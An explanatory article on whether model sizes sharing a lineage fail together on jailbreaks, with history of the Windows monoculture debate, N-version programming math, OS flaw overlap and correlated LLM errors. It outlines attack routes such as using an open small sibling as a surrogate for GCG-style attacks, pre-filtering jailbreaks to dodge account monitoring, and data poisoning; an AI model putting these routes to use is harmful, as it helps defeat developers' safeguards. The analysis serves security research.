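# Correlated safety failures across model sizes built from a shared lineage

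## How a family of model sizes is built, and what it means for one to compromise another

A model family is a set of language models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name and generation. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The smallest models run on a phone or a laptop and the largest need a server, but the developer usually reuses a good deal across sizes, including the training data, the software that splits text into pieces, the safety rules and sometimes the models themselves. Models with this common origin have a shared lineage.

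Reusing work across model sizes saves money but may make the models less secure. A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. If a model family is a monoculture, its sizes will fail together, and an attacker could use the least protected release to compromise the best protected one. Experiments have given different results for different kinds of attack, so it matters how a given family was built and what exactly "compromise" means.

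### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token can be a short word, a piece of a longer word, a punctuation mark, or a single character. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens using a vocabulary, which is a fixed list that gives each token a number. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

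The computation is a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers in it that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 31B model has 31 billion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models by what the developer publishes. An open-weight model comes with its parameters, so anyone can run, inspect or retrain it. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code. A closed-weight model's parameters stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders can only send text in and get text back.

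In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text through the model. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a chemistry lecture or a threatening letter. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, and includes safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes safety measures at both stages. OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biological threats, out of the pre-training data, reusing filters built for the closed model GPT-4o. It later trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests.

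Refusal is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. A model that refuses a plain request can comply when somebody rewords it. A jailbreak is an input that gets an answer safety training should prevent. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

### Four ways to build a family

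The simplest method is to train every size separately on the same corpus. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss fits this method. Its two models, with 116.8 and 20.9 billion parameters, share a tokenizer and a text dataset, and the larger took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train, almost ten times as much as the smaller. Each size starts from its own random parameters, so the models share only their training text and the rules they learned afterwards, not parameter values. Researchers rely on this similarity to isolate the effect of size. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how abilities carry over between languages, arranges its models in a grid of families and sizes so that architecture, tokenizer and pre-training mixture stay fixed while size varies.

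Distillation ties the sizes together more closely. A small model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary pre-training teaches a model to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. In the common form of distillation, the student instead learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If p(v) is the probability the teacher gives to token v and q(v) is the student's, training lowers the sum, over all tokens v, of p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), which reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student thus also learns which tokens the teacher ranks second and third, and it learns to give high probability to wrong tokens where the teacher does.

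That sum runs over the vocabulary, so it is simplest to compute when teacher and student share one. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) relies on this in its experiments. The Qwen3 models it uses, from 0.6B to 32B, share a tokenizer and a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, so each student and teacher receive identical token IDs. Alibaba had already trained the smaller Qwen3 models on outputs of larger ones. Google used distillation in both the pre-training and post-training of the Gemma 3 models, as *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes.

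Gemma 4, the current generation, is built in a similar way. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), its five sizes share a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, which Google's closed Gemini models also use. The report describes a single pre-training dataset with a cutoff of January 2025, a single approach to post-training, and one set of safety policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, hate speech and harassment, among other things. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, describes the models as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3.

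The sizes differ more in how they take in images and sound. An encoder is a separate network that turns an image or a recording into numbers the language model can use.

| Gemma 4 size | Parameters | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion effective | encoder of 150 million parameters | encoder of 305 million |
| E4B | 4.5 billion effective | encoder of 150 million | encoder of 305 million |
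| 12B | 12 billion | no encoder, fed in directly | no encoder, fed in directly |
| 26B-A4B | 26 billion, of which 3.8 billion work on any one token | encoder of 550 million | none |
| 31B | 31 billion | encoder of 550 million | none |

So all five models use the same tokenizer to process a written jailbreak, while a doctored photograph passes through one network in the 4.5B model, a larger one in the 31B model and hardly any in the 12B. Models in the same family can therefore be closely related for one type of attack and rather distantly related for another.

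A third method makes the small models by cutting down the large one. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) proposes training only the largest model of the family, then repeatedly pruning it and distilling it into smaller ones. Its 8B model needed one-fortieth as many training tokens as the previous 8B model in the same line. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral used this method to build its Ministral 3 family from the 24B model Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral removed the layers that amplified the signal least, reduced the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation, and deleted the least active units inside each remaining layer. The resulting 14B model performed worse, so Mistral trained it further to recover performance, with the 24B model as teacher. It then pruned the retrained 14B model to 8B and the retrained 8B model to 3B, using the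 original 24B model as teacher each time.

The parameters of the 3B model began as trimmed and rotated versions of those in the 24B parent. Mistral also copied the parent's 410-million-parameter image encoder into every size and froze it, retraining only the layer that connects it to the rest of the model. In post-training, all three sizes learned to follow instructions partly from Mistral Medium 3, a model outside the family. A lineage can therefore include several parent models, and the release name does not identify all of them.

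In the last arrangement, the models do not differ in size. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls them "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that only the safeguards differ, and his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) treats the two as one model, as he did with earlier pairs. Some of the safeguards are outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, describes classifiers, which are separate programs that check exchanges and block some of them. When the pairing began with Fable 5 in June, Anthropic routed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable sibling model, Claude Opus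 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Fable and Mythos share their entire lineage, which makes them a useful limiting case. A request that gets past both the model's own training and Fable's classifiers should also work on Mythos, which has the same training and laxer checks. But if someone with access to Mythos learns how to phrase a request so that the underlying model complies, Fable's classifiers may still catch it.

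### Failing together and helping an attacker

Concern about model families involves two different claims: that siblings fail on the same inputs, and that access to the weak model, the one less resistant to attack, helps an attacker against the strong one. People easily move from the first claim to the second because both suggest that the models are alike. But overlap in failures is symmetrical, whereas the second claim is about using one particular model to attack the other.

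There is good evidence that shared training produces overlapping vulnerabilities. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable each model was to each of many prompts, then compared the models in pairs. The corrected correlation between two models' vulnerabilities was 0.813 for a typical pair trained by the same recipe and 0.985 for a typical pair of what the paper calls MZ twins, by analogy with identical twins. A correlation of 1 is a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 is no linear relation. These correlations don't measure how often a jailbreak that works on one model also works on the other, since a model exactly one tenth as vulnerable as its sibling on every prompt would still have a correlation of 1 with it.

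Suppose researchers try 1,000 attacks on two sibling models. The weak model fails on 20% of them and the strong one on 2%, and every attack that succeeds against the strong model also succeeds against the weak one.

| | Strong model fails | Strong model holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model fails | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Weak model holds | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

All 20 attacks that work on the strong model also work on the weak one, so P(weak fails | strong fails) = 20/20 = 1. An attacker who holds the weak model needs to know the reverse, P(strong fails | weak fails), which is 20/200 = 0.1, so nine out of ten attacks that work on the weak model fail on the strong one.

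For yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation coefficient is the joint failure rate minus the product of the two separate rates, divided by the product of the standard deviations. The joint rate is 0.02 and the product of the rates is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, so the numerator is 0.016. The standard deviations are √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, which multiply to 0.056. The coefficient is about 0.29, the highest value these two failure rates allow, because the weak model fails in every case where the strong model does.

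If the correlation is still 0.29 but both models fail on 20% of attacks, they fail together on about 8.6% of attacks, and P(strong fails | weak fails) is about 0.43. The same coefficient therefore goes with a carry-over rate of 10% in one family and 43% in the other, so the correlation alone is not enough to determine whether the weak release is dangerous to the strong one.

A 10% success rate can still help an attacker. One who draws attacks at random and tries them directly on the strong model needs about 50 attempts per success, while one who first discards every attack that fails on the weak model needs about 10 on the strong model. This fivefold reduction could matter a lot if the strong model's developer watches for repeated attempts and closes accounts. If attempts are easy and unobserved, the attacker hardly needs the weak model.

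The example is also limited because its list of attacks is fixed in advance. Real attackers write new ones, and the weak model may help them do so even if its failures on a standard list barely overlap with its sibling's. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of current testing in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. Success rates for individual attacks assume that the attacker targets each model separately, while measures of transfer, the success of an attack on a model it wasn't made for, assume that the attacker uses a single input for all of them. They prefer to count how many distinct attacks it takes to break a given share of a pool of models.

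### The smallest model is not always the weakest

In the example, "weak" and "strong" refer to resistance, and the arithmetic is the same whichever model is larger. The smaller model is often the weaker one. In the experiments on identically trained models, mean vulnerability fell from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at one billion. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) cites an evaluation of 63 small models in which a 1.6B model was roughly four times as easy to break with plain requests as a 12B model from the same family.

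The same paper cites an opposite finding from HarmBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests, which showed no link between size and robustness within model families from 7B to 70B. In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, the two gpt-oss models, which differ nearly sixfold in size, both performed about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. *JailBound* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often on a mid-sized model than on any smaller or larger one it tested in three series. These were the 14B model in Qwen2.5, the 9B in Qwen3.5 and the 12B in Gemma.

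Larger models can even be easier to attack than smaller ones. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested GCG, an attack that uses a model's own parameters to search for text that breaks its refusals, and it succeeded 33% of the time on a 1.5B model and 55% on a 32B one. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted a harmful question into the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and the smallest model of each family resisted best. This resistance is less impressive than it sounds, because attacks also counted as unsuccessful when the model carried on with its original task, which the smallest models did most often.

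The developer's choices probably affect a model's resistance to jailbreaks more than its size does. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), 30.8% of attacks succeeded against a 3B Llama model and 18.4% against an 8B Llama, as one would guess, but 62% succeeded against Mistral's 7B model. Finding the weak member of a family therefore requires testing.

### Five routes from one sibling to another

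Access to one model could matter to the safety of another in at least five ways, and experiments have tested each of them.

1. The same input works on both. Somebody finds a jailbreak on one size and sends it unchanged to the other.
2. The small model serves as a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect and use to prepare attacks on one that stays closed. GCG and similar methods need the parameters, so a closed model is out of their direct reach, but an open sibling is not.
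3. The small model's weights disclose facts about the large one. If the two share a vocabulary, for instance, the open model may reveal which tokens training hardly touched, and a closed sibling may handle the same tokens erratically.
4. Both models learn a flaw from shared data. Documents that an attacker plants on the web can end up in the corpus from which a developer trains every size.
5. Students inherit their teacher's flaws. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suspect that distillation silently passes the exploitable defects of large models on to every student, and they point to earlier work in which it transmitted traits that were invisible in the training data.

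The access an attacker needs depends heavily on the attack. Reusing a jailbreak requires only the ability to send text to both models, so two closed siblings are as exposed to it as two open ones. Gradient-based work on a surrogate, or reading facts off the weights, requires a download, so the developer makes these attacks possible by publishing the small model. Weaknesses from planted data and inherited flaws would exist in the large model even if the small one had never been released. Keeping the small model private would only remove an easy place to look for them.

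## The Windows monoculture argument of 2003 and the tests of software diversity

Security specialists argued about shared flaws long before anyone released a family of language models. In September 2003 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group and long-standing critic of Microsoft, published *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven of them. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that a single attack could disable most of the world's computers because most ran Windows. After the report appeared, its lead author, Daniel Geer, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake (Naraine, 2006, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*).

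Two copies of Windows are far more alike than two sizes of Gemma. But the 2003 paper proposed mixing different systems, which only works if they fail on different inputs. Software engineers had already tested that assumption, and their results apply to language models too.

### One flaw on every machine

Geer and colleagues cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that identical software has identical flaws, so an attacker who can break into one Windows computer can break into nearly all of them. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), one of the seven co-authors, compared this to the Irish potato famine, in which genetically identical potatoes succumbed together.

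A worm is a program that breaks into a computer and uses it to attack others, so its attacks cascade as each victim adds to the attacking force. The Nimda and Slammer worms had recently spread very quickly, and Geer and colleagues explained that the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Geer and colleagues worried less about attacks on single indispensable systems such as air traffic control, since a government can protect a few of those with money and trained staff. Home and office users had no such protection, and their number was growing fastest.

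Extra copies of the same system do not protect against a cascade. A backup machine helps when the main one breaks down by chance, because two machines rarely do so at the same moment. But a design flaw in the main machine is also in the backup. "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" therefore distinguished redundancy (having more machines) from diversification (having different ones) and argued that only diversification limits a cascade.

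They did not expect patches to solve the problem. By 16 September that year, Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches, about one every six days. Many home users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems did not dare install patches casually. The patch against Slammer had been available for six months when the worm struck. *CyberInsecurity* also argued that Windows had unusually many security flaws. It put the Windows code at four to six times the size of competing systems, assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size, and estimated that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This estimate was extrapolated from code size rather than based on a count of flaws, and it is probably the weakest step in the report.

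The main remedy proposed was to cap any one operating system at half the computers in a critical industry or in government. To make switching possible, the authors wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems. They saw little value in splitting the company into an operating-system firm and an applications firm, because that would replace one monopoly with two.

They wrote that the cap would "moot monoculture risk", which seems too strong. A worm that tries addresses at random would find about half as many vulnerable machines per attempt, so it would spread more slowly at first. It would spare half the machines but could still shut down half the hospitals in a country.

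### What diversity costs

Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, pairs a short version of Geer's case with a reply by Dave Aucsmith. Geer argued that a network of identical computers needs ever more work from its administrators, just as a field with a single crop needs ever more fertiliser and pesticide. Aucsmith answered that organisations standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain. Many also write their own applications, which they would have to rewrite for each additional system. He added that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible, even though doing so would reduce the chance that one design defect grounds the whole fleet.

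Aircraft makers disagree about whether to use diverse software within an aircraft. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus put separately developed software into the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

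A uniform system is also easier to patch, since the vendor writes one fix and each organisation tests it once. Notes published by CAIDA, an internet research group, advise against campaigning for "genetic diversity" in software. Their author was unsure how much harder diverse software would be to manage, thought it would require much more testing, and complained that a financial firm handling about a billion dollars a day online already couldn't cope with the Mozilla browser. According to the same notes, uniformity did not help during the outbreak of the Code Red worm, when many administrators left Microsoft's web server unpatched because the patch broke a security product they also used.

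Diversity also gives defenders more flaws to deal with. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* points out that all software has security bugs, however widely it is used. Suppose an organisation runs two systems, and each has a 10% chance of being compromised in a given month, independently of the other. The chance that both are compromised is 1%, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%. With only one system, the organisation would have a 10% chance of losing everything and would otherwise lose nothing. Diversity therefore makes total loss ten times less likely but some loss almost twice as likely. This helps a hospital that can stay open with one working system, but it also puts patient records at greater risk if a thief can steal them from either system.

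Other critics doubted that the operating system was the right thing to diversify. In *Re: Monoculture*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Sommerfeld (2003) considered a shared implementation more dangerous than a shared protocol, because most exploitable problems come from errors in the code rather than in the protocol. In *There's More than One Monoculture*, Coffee (2006) suggested that a common operating system might be the least dangerous monoculture.

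Some organisations took up the seven authors' advice in part. *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (O'Grady, 2003) noted that the research firm Gartner recommended using other platforms in certain areas. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to resist worms. According to Naraine, Geer felt "total vindication". Scrambling makes copies of one product differ, so a worm has to guess again for each one, while the vendor still has only one product to maintain.

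### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers had been interested in software diversity since the 1970s, mainly to protect against accidents. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on a share p of inputs and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on only a share p² of inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

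Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

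Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much more closely linked than these totals suggest. One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures were independent, the two would be expected to fail together on 0.3 inputs in a million. The Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed. Those inputs made up only 35% of the Irvine program's failures, so the link was weaker in the other direction.

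Programmers can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program.

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Their programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and they warned that other applications might give different results. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the experiment's data, majority votes among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios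 did worse than some single programs.

### Why independent programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already found a simple explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a given task and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. This share is near 0 for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

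Now draw two programs at random, independently of each other. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, inputs vary, so the overall probability that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

Var θ = E[θ²] − (E θ)²

Moving a term to the other side gives the result:

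P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

The term (E θ)² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless all inputs that occur are equally hard, so two programs drawn independently will otherwise fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. A random program then fails on 1% of inputs, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01² = 0.0001 of inputs. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, which is ten times as high. The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of θ. Once one program has failed, the input must come from the hard tenth, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 1% to 10%.

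The variance has the opposite effect for a defender who loses if either program fails. The probability of at least one failure is the sum of the two failure rates minus the rate of joint failure:

P(at least one fails) = 2 E θ − (E θ)² − Var θ

In the example this is 0.019, slightly below the 0.0199 that independence would give, because fewer inputs cause any failure when failures overlap.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how misleading the assumption of independence can be. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program fails on two inputs in ten thousand, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. They would need five programs if failures were independent, but they need seventeen because inputs vary in difficulty. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding voters makes the result worse, since the majority is usually wrong.

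If two sibling language models fail on many of the same prompts, their shared lineage may be responsible, but the prompts may also be hard for any model. Researchers need to compare the siblings with unrelated models of similar strength to tell the two explanations apart. The same caution applies when several employers screen applicants with similar algorithms, or when engineers pool the answers of several models.

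### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability of joint failure becomes:

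P(both fail) = E θ_A · E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and joint failures are rarer than independence predicts. Suppose again that each method fails with probability 0.1 on a tenth of inputs. If the two hard tenths are the same, the programs fail together on 0.001 of inputs, as before. If the methods share only half of their hard inputs, the rate falls to 0.0005, and if they share none, the programs never fail together.

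However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that using a less reliable method for one of the two programs can make the pair less reliable, even when the two methods' failures are unrelated. If method B fails with probability 0.2 on every input, a program made with A and one made with B fail together on 0.002 of inputs, twice the rate for two programs made with A. Littlewood and colleagues also saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project without measuring it.

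Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike in their remaining failures. If developers test every version on the same inputs, they fix the failures those inputs reveal and miss the same gaps in each version. Something similar could happen to a model family when a developer uses one set of harmful prompts to safety-train every size. Each size would refuse more often, but a larger share of the remaining failures might be common to all sizes.

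Language models have renewed interest in software diversity. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program now that models have lowered the cost of writing code. Repeated samples from one model come close to Eckhardt and Lee's assumption of independent draws from a single population, so the versions would still tend to fail together on the parts of a problem that the model tends to get wrong.

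### How many flaws operating systems share

In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) used the US National Vulnerability Database to study how many flaws commercial operating systems share, which experiments with student programs don't show. They collected reports on eleven operating systems from 1994 to September 2010 and discarded unclear or disputed entries, leaving 1,887 flaws. Then they counted how many affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

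| Pair | Flaws in the one named first | Flaws in the other | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000, Windows 2003 | 481 | 343 | 253 |
| Windows 2003, Windows 2008 | 343 | 118 | 95 |
| Debian, Red Hat | 201 | 369 | 61 |
| OpenBSD, FreeBSD | 142 | 258 | 53 |
| Solaris, OpenSolaris | 400 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenBSD, Windows 2000 | 142 | 481 | 3 |
| NetBSD, Ubuntu | 126 | 87 | 0 |

Systems with a common origin share many more flaws than unrelated systems do. Windows 2003 inherited much of its code from Windows 2000, and 74% of its flaws also affected the older system. Debian and Red Hat are both versions of Linux but share fewer flaws than Garcia and colleagues expected. They found that the distributors adapt the kernel (the core of the operating system) and much of the software around it. Two systems from the same family may therefore have less in common than their shared name suggests.

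The flaws two systems share can also be a large fraction of one system's flaws and a small fraction of the other's. Of the 31 flaws in OpenSolaris, 27 (87%) also affected Solaris, but those 27 were only 7% of the flaws in Solaris. An attacker who starts with a flaw in OpenSolaris is therefore more likely to have one that affects both systems than an attacker who starts with a flaw in Solaris. The starting point also matters with a weak and a strong model.

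Garcia and colleagues then tested whether past data could help choose a good mixture. They counted only flaws outside optional applications that an attacker could exploit over a network. Using reports up to 2005, they chose Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD for a group of four servers. From 2006 to 2010, only one flaw affected more than one member of the group, and it affected Windows 2003 and OpenBSD. Four servers all running Debian would have shared nine flaws over the same period.

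This supports Geer's remedy, but diversity also means more patching. Over the whole period, the mixed group had at least 1,059 flaws of all kinds to patch, compared with 201 for Debian alone. The counts also give little support to the claim that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. Windows 2000 had 481, Solaris 400 and Red Hat 369.

The most widespread flaws were in shared protocols. A flaw in the design of TCP, the internet's basic transmission protocol, affected nine of the eleven systems. Two others affected six and involved protocols that different systems implement in similar ways. Separately written code gives no protection against an error in the rules that all the programs follow, though Sommerfeld may well be right that implementation errors cause most security problems.

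Garcia and colleagues did not regard their numbers as proof. The database lists flaws, not break-ins, and someone who reports a flaw in several systems may not have checked all of them. Researchers also examine popular systems more closely, so they may miss some overlap with obscure ones.

### From copies of Windows to sizes of a model

A model family most clearly resembles Windows when the developer copies a component unchanged across sizes. For instance, any weakness in the image encoder of Ministral 3 is present in all three sizes. A shared vocabulary is more like a shared protocol, because every size has to process text in the same pieces, but with its own parameters.

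Most of what the models in a family share is similar rather than identical. An exploit that works on one copy of Windows should work on any other copy with the same version and settings. Two model sizes trained separately on the same text may learn similar behavior, but a jailbreak that works on one may still fail on the other. The sizes are therefore more like Debian and Red Hat than like two copies of Windows 2000, and only testing can establish how much they share.

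Attackers also choose their inputs, whereas Eckhardt and Lee averaged over ordinary use. In the example with the hard tenth, an attacker who first tries inputs on another program and keeps the ones that make it fail raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, but only because this picks out the hard inputs. An attacker who already knows which inputs are hard gains nothing from the other program. If language models behaved this way, a small sibling would help an attacker mainly to find hard prompts, and an unrelated model with the same difficulties would work just as well.

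Cascades are less of a concern for chatbots than they were for Windows. An infected computer goes on to attack others, but a jailbroken chatbot usually just answers the person who wrote the jailbreak. The danger is greater when models work as agents that read each other's messages, because a prompt injection could in principle spread from one to the next. Some harms can also occur without any spread, since someone who wants dangerous instructions needs only one capable model that will provide them, even if related models refuse.

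Software and language models differ most in how they are repaired. A software vendor can often correct a few lines of code and send the same patch to every customer. Littlewood and colleagues define a fault as the set of inputs that stop failing once it is fixed. This definition also works for a language model, but no line of code contains the fault. The developer has to train the model further on examples of the failure and then test whether it also refuses reworded versions. Software patches can go wrong too, as Geer and colleagues stressed, but a programmer can at least inspect the lines that changed.

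Because the sizes have separate parameters, the developer must also retrain and test each of them. A family can therefore have the common flaws of a monoculture without its main advantage, a single patch for every copy. A developer can, however, put the same updated external classifier in front of every size it hosts. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Most owners of unpatched computers during the Slammer outbreak would presumably have wanted the fix, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install one.

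## Shared mistakes among 349 language models

Garcia and colleagues could count shared flaws in operating systems because a public database lists them. Language models have no such database, but public leaderboards record which questions each model gets wrong, so researchers can check whether related models make the same mistakes. The idea that they might comes partly from research on algorithms that screen job applicants.

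### When two firms share an accurate algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the rival's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

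Suppose three people apply and only one of them is any good. Each firm's evaluator ranks her first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order (the Mallows model), a firm's chances of hiring her are:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.3% |
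| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.7% chance of hiring the good applicant, instead of the 44.2% it would have had if neither used the algorithm. When the shared ranking puts her last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second, independent ranking would often have put her higher.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When independent rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate in a ranking must still be better on average than the second. And the firm that hires second must do better when its rival ranks less accurately. The loss in the example is small, and a much more accurate algorithm would remove it. But the result shows that a monoculture can do harm without a worm or another unusual event.

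### Sharing data and sharing models

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from identical algorithms to similar ones. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same data or models tend to fail the same people. To test this, the researchers divided the rate at which all systems fail a person by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people and both fail the same 3%, the ratio is 0.03/(0.1 × 0.1) = 3.

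One set of experiments used simple classifiers trained on credit and census records. Classifiers trained on the same sample generally had a higher ratio than those trained on separate samples from the same source, although their error rates were almost identical. There were exceptions, partly because few people are failed by every system, which makes the ratio unstable.

Sharing a model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch and built others on CLIP, a large image model, either by retraining all its parameters or by keeping them fixed and adding a simple classifier on top. The classifiers trained from scratch shared the most failures, although the researchers had expected them to share the fewest. They suspected that CLIP's much broader training data kept the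 classifiers built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

They also adapted RoBERTa, a language model, to four text-classification tasks. Keeping its parameters fixed again produced more shared failures than retraining all of them. But a third method, which kept 99.92% of the parameters unchanged, produced about as many shared failures as full retraining. The number of parameters two models share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together. This calls for caution in predicting shared failures within families such as Ministral 3, whose smaller models start from trimmed parameters of the largest.

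Raghavan has become more doubtful about one feared harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that every decision-maker rejects the same person.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested these ideas on far more models. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard of open models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes closed models. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

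Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. If a₁ and a₂ are the models' answers and y is the correct one, the measure is P(a₁ = a₂ | a₁ ≠ y and a₂ ≠ y).

When two models both get a four-option Helm question wrong, random choice among the three wrong options would make them agree 33% of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts chance agreement at 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

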